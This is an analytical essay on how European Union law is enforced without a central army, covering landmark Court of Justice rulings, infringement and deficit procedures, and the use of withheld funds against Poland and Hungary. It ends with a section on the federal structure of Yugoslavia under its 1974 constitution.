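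Both camps know that requiring a double majority, of voters and of cantons, would make approval harder. Blick's *EU-Debatte* estimates that a double majority takes about 55 per cent of the vote in practice, and HeadTopics' *Schweizer Politik* cites analyses that put the extra hurdle at five to seven points, because small, conservative cantons count for more than their share of the population. In 1992, 50.3 per cent of voters and most cantons rejected membership of the European Economic Area in a vote that required both majorities.

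The National Council's political institutions committee voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum on the EU package, with a double majority. Two days later the foreign-affairs committee, which leads on the package, announced that it had voted 15 to 10 for an optional referendum and 16 to 8 against writing the package into the constitution. The full chamber was due to debate the package in December 2026. According to cash's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket*, the popular vote is not expected until 2028, because the chambers cannot settle their differences before the end of the year and national elections follow in autumn 2027.

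The constitution guarantees the cantons a veto over amendments, but in a disputed case like this one parliament decides by simple majority whether the veto applies, and no court can overrule it. Members of parliament have strong views on the agreements themselves, so they are poor judges of the procedure. A pending popular initiative, the Kompass initiative, would take this decision away from parliament by requiring a double majority for every treaty that takes over foreign law.

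## How European Union law binds states without a European army

The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which would interpret EU law under the Swiss package, already does so for the EU's 27 members. It has no police, and no other EU institution has a force it could send against a government. Europol, the EU's police agency, cannot arrest anyone, and the armed officers of the border agency Frontex take instructions from the country that hosts them. Members still obey most judgments, even members such as Germany and France, which nobody could force to comply. Alexander Hamilton thought that, in the last resort, only soldiers could enforce a judgment against a government.

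### An importer's complaint

On 9 September 1960 the Dutch firm Van Gend & Loos imported ureaformaldehyde, a synthetic resin, from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged a duty of 8 per cent. The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, then had six members, and Article 12 of its treaty forbade them to raise duties on one another's goods. The firm argued that the duty had been 3 per cent when the treaty took effect in 1958. The customs inspector dismissed the objection, and the firm appealed to the Tariefcommissie, an Amsterdam tribunal with the final say in such cases.

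According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963), the tax authorities replied that in 1958 the resin had counted as an adhesive, which carried a 10 per cent duty, so the duty had not gone up. The tribunal left that point open. It suspended the case and requested a preliminary ruling from the Community's court, a procedure that lets national judges ask what the treaty means. It asked whether a private firm could rely on Article 12 in a Dutch court and, if so, whether the 8 per cent duty was an unlawful increase.

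Three of the six governments objected to the firm's claim. The Dutch argued that only another member or the Commission, the Community's executive, could accuse a state of breaking the treaty. They warned that a ruling for the firm could make states less willing to cooperate. The Belgians thought the question belonged to Dutch constitutional law. The Germans argued that Article 12 bound only states, which then had to change their own tariffs. The court's Advocate-General, who advises the judges, agreed that the article imposed a duty on states alone.

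In *Van Gend en Loos*, decided on 5 February 1963, the European Court of Justice ruled that the Community was "a new legal order of international law" whose subjects included citizens as well as member states. Article 12 of the treaty gave individuals rights that national courts had to protect, a doctrine now called direct effect. The article prohibited higher customs duties between members, even when the increase came from moving a product into another tariff class. The Dutch tribunal still had to establish what duty customs had actually charged in 1958.

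Direct effect greatly increased the number of people watching for breaches. The Commission has limited staff and often has diplomatic reasons to overlook a breach, whereas an importer who has overpaid knows it at once and wants the money back. When American states ignored requisitions in the 1780s, public creditors lost their interest payments but had no federal court in which to sue.

### An unpaid electricity bill

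Direct effect would have had little force if a national parliament could cancel it by passing a new law. Italy nationalized its electricity industry in 1962, and Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer with shares in one of the old companies, refused to pay a bill of 1,925 lire, about three dollars, to the new state company, ENEL. He claimed that the nationalization broke the treaty. The small-claims judge referred the question to both Italy's Constitutional Court and the European court. The Constitutional Court ruled first, treating the treaty like any other Italian statute, so that a newer statute prevailed over it.

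In July 1964, the European Court of Justice held in *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* that the treaty has its own legal system, which forms part of each member's law and takes precedence over national rules. The European Parliament's *Costa v Enel judgment* (2024) gives the court's main reason, which was that otherwise any state could escape a treaty rule by passing a domestic law, and the rules would soon differ from country to country. A chapter in *Great Judgments of the European Court of Justice* adds that the treaty did not let a member in difficulty suspend its obligations on its own authority, as a contrary statute would have done.

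Costa himself gained little. Only two of the articles the Milan judge cited had direct effect, one on the freedom to set up a business and the other on state monopolies. The court left that judge to decide whether Italy had broken the article on monopolies.

National courts took a long time to accept the primacy of EU law. Italy's Constitutional Court did not let ordinary judges set aside conflicting statutes until 1984, and France's highest administrative court resisted until 1989. The treaties still contain no article on primacy. A proposed European constitution would have included one, but French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, and the governments settled for a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007.

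### Defying Luxembourg means defying judges at home

The Court of Justice sends its preliminary ruling back to the judge who asked for it, and that judge then decides the case in an ordinary national judgment. If a Dutch customs office loses, it receives an order from a Dutch court under Dutch law. To keep the illegal duty, the government would have to tell its officials to disobey their own courts. Hamilton wanted American federal law to work in much the same way.

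In Britain, a national court enforced European law against an act of Parliament. The act, passed in 1988, was meant to keep Spanish-owned trawlers from registering as British and using up British fishing quotas. The owners sued in London. In 1990, after a ruling from the European Court of Justice, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ordered the government not to apply the disputed rules to them. The government obeyed, and years later it paid the owners about £55 million in compensation.

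Enforcement of EU law depends on national judges. The United States Supreme Court can reverse a state court that misreads federal law, but nobody can appeal from a national court to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A national court of last resort is supposed to ask the Court of Justice when the meaning of EU law is unclear. Only in 2018, in a case about French tax, did the Court first find a member state in breach because its highest court had failed to ask.

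### Letters, judgments and fines

Some breaches, such as a distant town discharging untreated sewage, give few people a good reason to sue their government. The treaties therefore also let the Commission act against governments directly. It often starts with informal talks. If those fail, it sends a letter of formal notice, which the government has two months to answer, and then a reasoned opinion setting out the breach. After that it can go to the Court of Justice. The first judgment usually only declares that the state has broken the law. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty or both.

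Most cases concern directives. A regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, applies directly, but a directive sets a goal that each country must pass its own law to achieve, usually within two years. Directives are laws for governments, the kind Hamilton thought futile. The European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024) counts 20,076 deadlines between 2012 and 2023, of which members missed 5,902, or 29 per cent. Each missed deadline led to a case against the state. By the end of 2023 the Commission had closed 5,433 of these cases, 4,185 of them after the first letter.

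The Commission opened 552 infringement cases in 2025 and closed 554 (Bonini, 2026, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures*). It sent 71 cases, involving 21 member states, to the Court and asked for fines in 20 of them. Around 95 per cent of cases end before they reach the Court, according to the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026).

That success rate is less impressive than it looks, because the Commission chooses which breaches to pursue and may close a case that the state has not fully put right. The rate also includes cases settled after years of delay. The average case closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years, and nearly a fifth had lasted more than five. The Commission referred 71 cases to the Court in 2025, or 13 for every 100 new cases, so the share that ends up in Court may be rising.

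Fines work more slowly. From 1992 to the end of 2023 the Court imposed them in 47 cases. In 31 of these the state changed its law, on average 1.3 years after the fine, and the fines totalled €258.9 million. In the other 16 the breach was continuing, and the fines had reached €1.41 billion. States had been paying for more than three years in 13 of those 16 cases, and for more than eight years in six. The Commission says this is because many of these judgments cover a large number of breaches, some of which require new infrastructure to fix. The fines are also small for a large state. Italy had paid just over €1 billion of the total for unresolved cases, about a thousandth of what its government spends in a year.

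The Commission intends to ask the Court for higher penalties, but it has limited means of collecting them. When it fines a company, a national bailiff can seize the company's property, though the treaty exempts states from that kind of enforcement. If a government refuses to pay, the EU can collect the money only by withholding funds the government was due to receive, as it did with Poland.

### What the centre cannot do

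Member states tolerate these courts partly because the Union holds only the powers that the treaties confer on it. As in the United States, the power over trade between members has been interpreted broadly, but it has limits. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a directive banning most tobacco advertising because the ban did not help trade enough to count as a market measure.

The EU budget is about 1 per cent of the members' national income, or nearly €200 billion in 2025, while members' own governments spend almost half of what their economies produce. The EU's largest source of income is national contributions, which are requisitions that members pay in proportion to their national income. Every government must consent to the EU's long-term budget and the rules on its income, and every country must also ratify those rules. For 2028 to 2034 the Commission has proposed a budget of about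 1.26 per cent of national income, including repayment of the debt the EU took on after the pandemic.

Most other EU laws need a majority of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council, which means 55 per cent of the members (15 of 27) representing at least 65 per cent of the population. A group that wants to block a law must also contain at least four members. Germany, France and Italy have about 47 per cent of the population, enough to keep a law below the 65 per cent threshold, but they cannot stop a law that the other 24 support unless a fourth government joins them. The 15 smallest members cannot pass a law without the larger ones because they fall short of the population threshold. An abstention in the Council has the same effect as a vote against.

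Tax, foreign policy, the admission of new members and changes to the treaties generally require unanimity. A single government can block any of these, as a single state could block amendments to the Articles of Confederation. The rule protects members from the centre and makes the EU slow to act in a crisis.

The EU also relies on its members to carry out almost everything it decides. The Commission employs about 32,000 people, fewer than the city of Paris. National customs officers collect the common tariff, national agencies pay farm subsidies, and national inspectors check food and factories. Swiss cantons carry out federal law in the same way. Every EU directive orders national parliaments to pass laws, and the American rule against commandeering would forbid such orders. The EU can rely on its members this way only because their parliaments and courts usually cooperate.

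### The price of leaving

A member may leave under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union by notifying the others, and it then has two years to negotiate the terms. After that, its membership ends with or without an agreement, unless all the governments agree to extend the deadline. The deadline puts more pressure on the departing member, which usually has more trade at stake.

Britain voted to leave in June 2016 by 52 to 48 per cent, gave notice in March 2017 and left on 31 January 2020 after three extensions. Nobody suggested using force to stop it, in contrast with South Carolina's secession in 1860. Leaving was still costly. Britain agreed to pay about £30 billion in outstanding obligations. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, assumes that the new trading terms will lower productivity by 4 per cent in the long run, though nobody can observe how Britain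 would have done inside the union. To avoid a border across Ireland, Northern Ireland still follows EU rules on goods, and the Court of Justice still makes the final decision on what those rules mean.

Eunews reported that in November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, declared Brexit a failure while in Brussels to seek a better deal. No other member state has started the procedure for leaving the EU.

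In the EU, a member's threat to leave can lose its bargaining value, as in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, even though the EU has no army and allows secession. Under free trade, firms build supply chains across borders, and cutting them does more damage the longer a state has been a member. Britain, which left, had its own currency and one of the EU's largest economies. A small member that uses the euro would find it much harder to leave. Members can still leave to escape outright oppression, but threatening to leave is a poor way to contest an ordinary law.

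### Did judges or governments build this?

Scholars disagree about why governments accepted a legal system that half of them had opposed in 1963. Joseph Weiler, in *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), gives judges much of the credit, but also argues that governments found it easier to accept increasingly binding treaty law because they gained a practical veto over new laws in the same years. France boycotted Community meetings for half a year from 1965, and afterwards the governments avoided outvoting any member on a matter it considered very important.

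Karen Alter, in *Establishing the Supremacy of European Law* (2001), examines what national judges stood to gain. A lower court that disagreed with its superiors could refer a question to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg and get a ruling that the higher courts could not easily overturn. Because this reduced the higher courts' influence, they took longer to accept the supremacy of European law. Politicians paid much more attention to who won each case than to the doctrine behind it. By the time the doctrine became a burden to them, removing it required a treaty change, which every member state had to ratify.

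The other school starts with governments. Andrew Moravcsik argues in *The Choice for Europe* (1998) that governments delegated power to common institutions so that they could hold one another to bargains that served their economic interests. Geoffrey Garrett had made a similar case about the single market in 1992. A trade agreement cannot foresee every dispute, so governments need someone to fill the gaps and report violations. A government will accept losing a case if the market is worth more to it than the case. Judges who know this have reason to be careful with powerful members.

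The 1963 ruling fits this second view poorly, because the Dutch, Belgian and German governments told the Court in writing that they had never agreed to direct effect. Governments' later actions fit it better. In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 they unanimously gave the Court the power to fine them. A protocol to the same treaty limited the cost of a 1990 ruling on equal pensions for men and women, so governments could agree to restrain the Court when they cared enough. Yet they did not use that treaty or any later one to challenge direct effect itself. Alter seems to explain better how the system began, and Moravcsik and Garrett why it lasted.

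The system also gives members fairly reliable information about who is breaking the law, which the American Confederation lacked. The Commission publishes its cases and the Court publishes its judgments. Each member is a defendant in some cases but gains from the others' compliance in many more. It also helps that members have had little reason to fear one another, since all joined as democracies and most have had American military protection. No evidence separates the effect of the courts from the effect of that protection.

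### Courts that refused to follow

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has long claimed the right to check whether the EU stays within its powers. On 5 May 2020 it acted on that claim against the Court of Justice for the first time. The European Central Bank had bought more than €2 trillion of government bonds, and the Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018 in answer to questions from the German court. The German court held that both institutions had exceeded their powers, because neither had properly weighed the programme's side effects on savers, house prices and public debt. It gave the European Central Bank three months to supply the missing reasoning, or Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

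The dispute ended quietly. The European Central Bank passed documents to the German government and parliament, which declared themselves satisfied. In 2021 the German court rejected a request to enforce its ruling further. The Commission opened an infringement case that June and closed it in December, after the German government formally recognized the primacy of EU law.

In Poland the government sided with the national Constitutional Tribunal against the EU's court in Luxembourg. In July 2021 the Tribunal refused to recognize the Luxembourg court's interim orders on the organization of Polish courts. On 7 October, in a case brought by the prime minister, it declared parts of the EU treaties, as the Luxembourg court interpreted them, contrary to the Polish constitution. It also denied Polish judges the power to check whether other judges had been properly appointed.

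This exposed the weak point in a system that relies on national courts, because a government can obey its highest court while defying the EU if that court is on its side. According to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate* (2025), judges appointed under the Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, still dominate Poland's Constitutional Tribunal.

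The Commission sued Poland in 2023 and won on every point on 18 December 2025. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025) explains that national courts cannot decide for themselves how far the EU's powers extend and must ask for a preliminary ruling if they have doubts. Nor can Poland plead its constitutional identity to escape values it accepted when it joined. The judges also held that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent court under EU law, because parliament had elected three of its members in 2015 to seats that were already filled and the appointment of its president a year later had also broken the rules.

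The tribunal rejected the ruling, saying it rested on a false premise because EU law does not stand above Polish law. By then the government no longer supported the tribunal, because an election in 2023 had brought in a coalition that accepts the Luxembourg court's authority. Polskie Radio reported that the tribunal's judges had gone unpaid for months after budget cuts. Voters did at least as much as judges to isolate the tribunal, and the next election could end its isolation.

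Calhoun and Webster disagreed in the nullification crisis about who decides where the centre's powers end, and the EU faces the same question. If each member decides, the law will mean different things in different countries, but if the centre's own court decides, the members must trust a judge who belongs to the other party. The German court asks the EU's court in Luxembourg first and refuses to apply EU law only when the EU has obviously exceeded its powers. According to *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026), the December judgment rules out even this, because no national constitutional court may override EU law by reviewing the limits of the EU's powers. The German court has not withdrawn its claim to review those limits.

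## When European Union members break the rules

National judges can enforce much of EU law against their own governments, but nobody can sue a government for borrowing too much. The treaty bars even the Commission from using its ordinary infringement procedure against an excessive deficit. Instead, the other governments decide whether to punish the offender. They have tried to punish members over deficits and over the independence of courts, and they got further once they began withholding money.

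### The vote of 25 November 2003

Countries that share a currency have reason to worry about each other's debts, because heavy borrowing by one can raise interest rates for all or end in a bailout. The Maastricht Treaty therefore set limits of 3 per cent of GDP for a government's yearly deficit and 60 per cent for its debt. Germany, which distrusted its less thrifty neighbours, pressed for deadlines and penalties, and the governments agreed to them in the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997.

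Under the excessive deficit procedure, the Commission reports a breach. The members' finance ministers, meeting as the Council, then decide whether the deficit is excessive and recommend a correction. If the government does too little, they can declare that it has taken no effective action, then order it to make cuts and, if it uses the euro, fine it. In 2003 each of these steps needed a two-thirds majority of weighted votes.

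Germany was among the first to break the limit. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* dates the Commission's report on Germany to 19 November 2002 and its report on France to 2 April 2003. Both governments missed their deadlines. In autumn 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to order cuts, but offered France an extra year, until 2005, to comply.

The ministers voted on 25 November 2003. An American diplomatic cable published by Scoop lists eight governments that supported the finding of no effective action: Denmark, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Austria, the Netherlands, Finland and Greece. Denmark and Sweden could not vote on the order to make cuts, because they did not use the euro. A government could not vote on its own case either, which left 60 votes in the case against France. The Commission needed 40 and got 30. Germany's ten votes would have been exactly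 enough to pass the order, as would France's ten in the case against Germany, but neither government supported the order against the other.

The ministers instead passed a resolution that, according to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France*, welcomed the two governments' promises to bring their deficits below 3 per cent in 2005 and suspended the procedures. The European Central Bank warned the same day, in its *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions*, that this carried "serious dangers". The Commission sued the Council. In July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the suspension but, according to its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004), rejected as inadmissible the complaint that the ministers had failed to act. The court could not supply the ten missing votes. In 2005 the governments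 loosened the pact. France and Germany brought their deficits below the limit within three years, and neither paid a fine.

### Fines too large to use

After the Greek debt crisis, the EU reversed its voting rule for fines. Under a 2011 law, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro member takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers votes against it within ten days. The 2003 order against France would have passed under such a rule, because the governments that did not back it held 30 votes, ten fewer than they would have needed to stop it. In a 2012 treaty, the euro members also promised to support the Commission at the earlier stages of the procedure unless a qualified majority of them objected.

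This made it much harder for governments to protect one another, but it also meant that little would happen unless the Commission was willing to act. In July 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal had taken no effective action. Spain's 2015 deficit was about 5 per cent of GDP and Portugal's was more than 4 per cent. The normal fine was 0.2 per cent of GDP, about €2 billion for Spain, but the Commission could reduce it if the government made a reasoned request or economic circumstances were exceptional. The Commission recommended a fine of zero for both countries, citing their reforms and recent economic hardship, and the ministers accepted.

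The politics of that summer also favoured leniency. Britain had voted to leave the EU five weeks earlier, and Spain had only a caretaker government after two inconclusive elections. A large fine would have widened the deficit that prompted it. The Commission was also not known for treating members alike. In May its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said that France received leeway "because it is France".

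The EU was able to impose a much smaller fine for a clearer offence. In 2015 EU ministers fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its health spending.

### Bulgaria's turn

Under rules reformed in 2024, each government agrees with the Council on a limit for the growth of its net expenditure over several years. Net expenditure excludes interest payments and allows for new taxes, so it reflects a government's decisions better than the deficit, which also rises in a recession. The reform also reduced fines, which are now at most 0.02 per cent of GDP. Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said of the change that massive fines were supposed to discourage governments from breaking the rules but had also discouraged enforcement, according to Politico, as relayed by Antena 3's *Premieră în Uniunea Europeană*.

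Ten members were under the procedure in November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* reports that the Commission kept eight of the cases on hold, including those of France, Italy and Poland, and decided not to open one for Germany. The Commission asked the ministers to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action. Both countries could lose some EU funds. Hungary cannot be fined because it does not use the euro, but Bulgaria, which adopted it in January, could become the first member to pay a fine for its deficit.

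Roumen Radev, Bulgaria's prime minister, called this unfair, complaining that other members had excessive deficits and were not reducing them at all, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). Bulgaria's debt is also far below the 60 per cent limit. But its spending far exceeded what the ministers had allowed. They had told Bulgaria to keep the growth of net expenditure to 4.2 per cent in 2026, and Fakti's *EC recommends a fine for Bulgaria over excessive deficit* puts the actual figure between 10.1 and 10.7 per cent. France, by comparison, was heading for 1.4 per cent against an agreed 1.2, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*.

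Based on these figures, the Commission had a fair reason to treat Bulgaria differently from France. France's public finances are not necessarily in better order, because each country negotiates its own spending path, and a government with a large deficit complies if it keeps to that path. The rule will face a harder test when a large member overshoots its path by several points.

The fine would be about €25 million. Radev called the sum "symbolic" but said the fine would damage the country's reputation. Fakti's *Tsvetelina Petkova to Rumen Radev* explains that the finance ministers would first have to adopt the finding at a meeting due in December, and that the Commission would then propose the fine once the amended rules were in force, by January 2027.

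### Article 7 and its protectors

A separate procedure, Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, lets the other members suspend a government's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the union's values, which include democracy and the rule of law. Four-fifths of the other members, now 21 of 26, can declare a clear risk of such a breach if the European Parliament consents. Before voting rights can be suspended, the leaders of all the other members must agree that the breach exists. A qualified majority can then suspend them.

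The rule bars the accused member from voting and depends on the others to judge the case on its merits. In December 2017 the Commission started the procedure against Poland, where the Law and Justice government had brought the courts under political control, and in September 2018 the European Parliament started it against Hungary. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister since 2010, promised to veto any sanction on Poland, and the Polish government promised to do the same for Hungary. Some lawyers suggested trying both cases together, so that neither country could vote on the other's, but the treaty does not clearly allow this.

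Hungary and Poland could not block the first stage, a warning, by themselves, since that takes six members. The ministers held hearings on both countries but never voted on a warning. Many were unwilling to antagonize a colleague over one when a veto would block any further step. Hungary lost Poland's protection when Law and Justice left office there, but Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, later said that he would veto a suspension of Hungary's vote.

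### A million euros a day

In July 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber of its Supreme Court, which could punish judges for their rulings. The government left the chamber working, and in October the Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland.

The penalty had some effect, although Poland also had larger sums at stake, because the Commission had made the country's share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund conditional on changes to the treatment of judges. In 2022 the Polish parliament replaced the Disciplinary Chamber with a new one, and in April 2023 the Court halved the daily penalty in response. The penalty ended that June, when the Court gave its final judgment, and had by then cost Poland roughly €550 million. The Commission did not accept the new chamber as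 a full remedy. Parliament passed a further bill, but the president sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal, where it stalled.

Law and Justice lost its majority in the election of October 2023, and Donald Tusk formed a coalition that promised to restore the independence of the courts. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion in recovery and regional funds, nearly a fifth of its annual GDP. The Commission based this decision largely on the new government's plan and some early steps, because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could still veto laws. In May it withdrew the Article 7 case. Many judges appointed under the disputed rules remained in office, so Poland received money well before it had carried out the reforms the funding was meant to encourage.

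### Withholding money from Hungary

In December 2020 the EU created a more general tool, the conditionality regulation, which lets the Council suspend payments to a member whose breaches of the rule of law affect, or seriously risk affecting, the sound management of EU money in a sufficiently direct way. The Commission proposes the suspension, and a qualified majority of governments must approve it. Hungary and Poland together have about a tenth of the EU's population, so they could not protect each other as they had under Article 7.

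The two governments could still veto the long-term budget and the recovery fund, which needed unanimity, and they blocked both until the other leaders offered a compromise. Under it, the Commission would wait for the Court of Justice to rule on the regulation before using it. The Court upheld the regulation in February 2022, and the Commission started a case against Hungary that April, weeks after Orbán had won a fourth consecutive term.

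In December 2022 the Council suspended €6.3 billion of regional aid (cohesion funds) to Hungary. Law Society Gazette's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026) lists the grounds as weak anti-corruption safeguards, conflicts of interest and systemic irregularities in public procurement. The Council also barred new grants to the trusts that ran many Hungarian universities, which cut them off from the Erasmus+ exchanges and the Horizon research programme. The Commission held back further sums under the rules of the recovery fund and the regional aid programmes.

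To get its EU money, Orbán's government passed a judicial reform in 2023, and that December the Commission found the reform sufficient to release €10.2 billion. The timing looked bad because, as Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reported, a summit on Ukraine was due to begin the next day and Hungary had already said it would tie its decisions there to the money it was owed. At the summit, Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, but he then blocked a large aid package for several weeks. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release.

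In June 2024 the Court also fined Hungary for failing to comply with a 2020 ruling that it was unlawfully denying people access to asylum. The Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million at once and €1 million for every further day it did not comply. Hungary did not pay, and the Commission again deducted the money. The total would have reached about €870 million by the election of April 2026, but Orbán kept the policy.

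By then Hungary could not access roughly €18 billion of EU funds, or around 8 per cent of a year's GDP, according to CEPS's *Orban's defeat opens the door to EU funds* (2026). Of this, €10.4 billion came from the recovery fund and would be lost if Hungary did not meet the conditions by the end of August.

### After the election of April 2026

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April with a majority large enough to change the constitution. On 29 May he and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced terms for releasing €16.4 billion. The Hungarian parliament first had to pass the agreed laws, as the MEP Daniel Freund (2026) stressed, whereas the Commission had released Poland's money largely based on a plan. *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* (Pala, 2026) lists commitments to strengthen Hungary's anti-corruption authority, phase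 out the university trusts and join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had refused to do.

The new government worked quickly. Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reported that the Council lifted the 2022 measures in October, freeing €4.2 billion. Hungary had lost the other €2.1 billion of the original €6.3 billion because suspended money lapses after about two years. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the €10 billion from the recovery fund. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) cites sources who expected a "minimal" penalty for the unmet condition. About €2 billion more remained blocked over asylum, academic freedom and a child protection law, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*.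 Hungary promised to resolve these issues by the end of the year.

### Why withholding worked better than ordering

Withholding money got governments to act where orders had not, in large part because the sums were so large. The Polish penalty came to about €550 million in all, while the blocked funds were worth some 250 times as much. The EU also has to collect a fine from an unwilling government, whereas it keeps suspended funds until the government acts.

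Withholding funds only works on members that receive a lot of EU money. In the years before the suspension, Hungary received around 4 per cent of its GDP from the EU budget. Germany receives about 0.3 per cent and pays more than a fifth of the budget, so if the Commission withheld German funds, Germany could do far more damage by withholding its contribution. Such threats have worked better on poorer members. According to Newmoney's *Κομισιόν*, Dombrovskis cited Romania as a country whose corrections had kept its EU funds flowing.

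Nineteenth-century confederations could send troops against small members but not safely against the strongest. The EU uses financial pressure instead of troops and has a similar problem, although a failed attempt to pressure a strong member would do it far less harm. To hold France and Germany to the rules, it still depends on courts, reputation and the value of the single market.

### Did voters or the EU bring the change?

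The strongest objection to all this is that voters, rather than the EU, brought about the change, since both governments gave way only when they lost elections. Law and Justice changed the name and membership of a disciplinary body but kept its judges. Orbán made enough changes to get €10.2 billion, then went without the rest for more than two years.

The partial reforms of 2022 and 2023 are evidence against the doubt, because sitting governments passed them to get the money. The evidence is weak, since neither reform changed who held power over the courts. The more important question is whether the missing money helped the opposition win. Magyar campaigned on a promise to recover it, and according to a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026), Tisza's electoral promises centred on unfreezing the funds. But Hungary's economy had also stagnated for years, and voters were angry about corruption.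 It is reasonable to believe that the loss of the funds helped Magyar, but it is impossible to say by how much, because there is no comparable election in which Hungary kept them.

The EU's influence on what happened after the election is easier to see. Magyar's government had its own reasons to fight corruption, but the August deadline and the list of conditions probably explain why it passed so many specific laws within months. Withholding funds can be useful even if it never brings down a government, because it gives the next one a reason to act quickly. In the meantime, it also harms ordinary people, such as the Hungarian students who lost their exchanges.

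### Is conditionality encroachment?

Orbán called the conditions foreign interference. According to Brussels Signal's *Brussels unblocks €16.4 billion for Hungary after Magyar agrees reforms as expected* (2026), critics of the May deal will see the money as payment for complying with the Commission's agenda. The charge is serious because the treaties leave the organization of courts, schools and family policy largely to the members, and a centre that cannot legislate on a subject might still get its way by attaching conditions to funding. American states make the same complaint about federal grants, though the conditions must at least be related to the purpose of the grant.

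The conditionality regulation passes a test of that kind fairly well. Members that pay for Hungary's roads have a legitimate interest in whether officials steer the contracts to friends, and the Court of Justice upheld the regulation because it protects the budget rather than punishing breaches of the rule of law in general. It is harder to defend withholding money on that basis over a child protection law that restricts what minors may see about homosexuality, because the law is less closely tied to the spending. There the Commission relies on a separate rule that regional funds must be spent in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

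How the Commission uses its discretion also matters. It released money to Orbán on the eve of a summit where it needed his cooperation, and to Tusk before his reforms had become law. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they make it easier to claim that the Commission rewards governments for their politics. Published criteria, a vote in the Council and the right to go to court limit that danger, although Hungary and Poland both lost when they sued.

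The Commission wants to keep conditionality and extend it in the budget that starts in 2028. Every government has to approve that budget, so members who fear conditionality can still bargain over it.

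## Two federations that did not hold: Yugoslavia and Russia

The European Union has no army, and Britain is the only member to have left. Yugoslavia's central government commanded one of the larger armies in Europe, yet four of its six republics left in 1991 and 1992. Russia kept nearly all its territory after 1991, but its regions lost the powers that had made it a federation in practice.

### The constitution of 1974

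Yugoslavia had six republics: Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia, Montenegro and Macedonia. Two provinces inside Serbia, Kosovo and Vojvodina, had almost the same rights. The constitution of February 1974 gave the federation only the powers it listed. One chamber of the federal parliament consisted of delegations from the eight republican and provincial assemblies, and every delegation had to agree to its decisions on the size of the federal budget, money and credit, foreign trade and economic planning. Constitutional amendments also needed the consent of all eight assemblies, so any one of them could block a reform.

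Šturanović (2024), in *Federalizam po Ustavu SFRJ iz 1974. godine*, describes these as confederal clauses in a federal constitution. He argues that the vetoes blocked decision-making and that the lack of political pluralism also kept Yugoslav federalism from working.

After 1980, Yugoslavia's head of state was a collective presidency, which commanded the armed forces. Each republic and province sent one member, and the chair rotated among them every year. The head of the ruling party, the League of Communists, also had a seat until 1988. After that the presidency had eight members, and a decision needed five votes.

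These rules mattered little while Josip Broz Tito was alive. He had led the country since the Second World War and settled disputes through the party, removing Croatia's leaders in 1971 and Serbia's in 1972. After he died in May 1980, nobody could dismiss a republic's leadership.

### Serbia's four votes

Serbian politicians reasonably complained that under the constitution the provinces could veto decisions in Serbia's parliament, while Serbia had no similar say in theirs. Slobodan Milošević, who won control of the Serbian party in September 1987, built his career on this grievance. By early 1989 his allies had replaced the leaders of Vojvodina, Kosovo and Montenegro through mass rallies and party purges. That spring Serbia amended its own constitution and took back most of the provinces' powers.

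The provinces kept their seats in the federal presidency. Milošević could now usually count on four of the eight votes, one short of a majority but enough to block anything. The provinces had received their votes partly as a check on Serbia, but once Serbia chose the people who cast them, it had three votes instead of one. The rule of one vote per member depended on no member controlling another, and the constitution contained no remedy if one did.

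### Payments withheld and money printed

In December 1989 Slovenia banned a rally that Milošević's supporters planned to hold in its capital, Ljubljana. Serbian organizations called for a boycott of Slovene goods, and Slovenia cut its contributions to federal aid for poorer regions. In October 1990 Serbia put special taxes on goods from Slovenia and Croatia. By the end of that year all three republics were withholding tax revenue they owed the federal budget.

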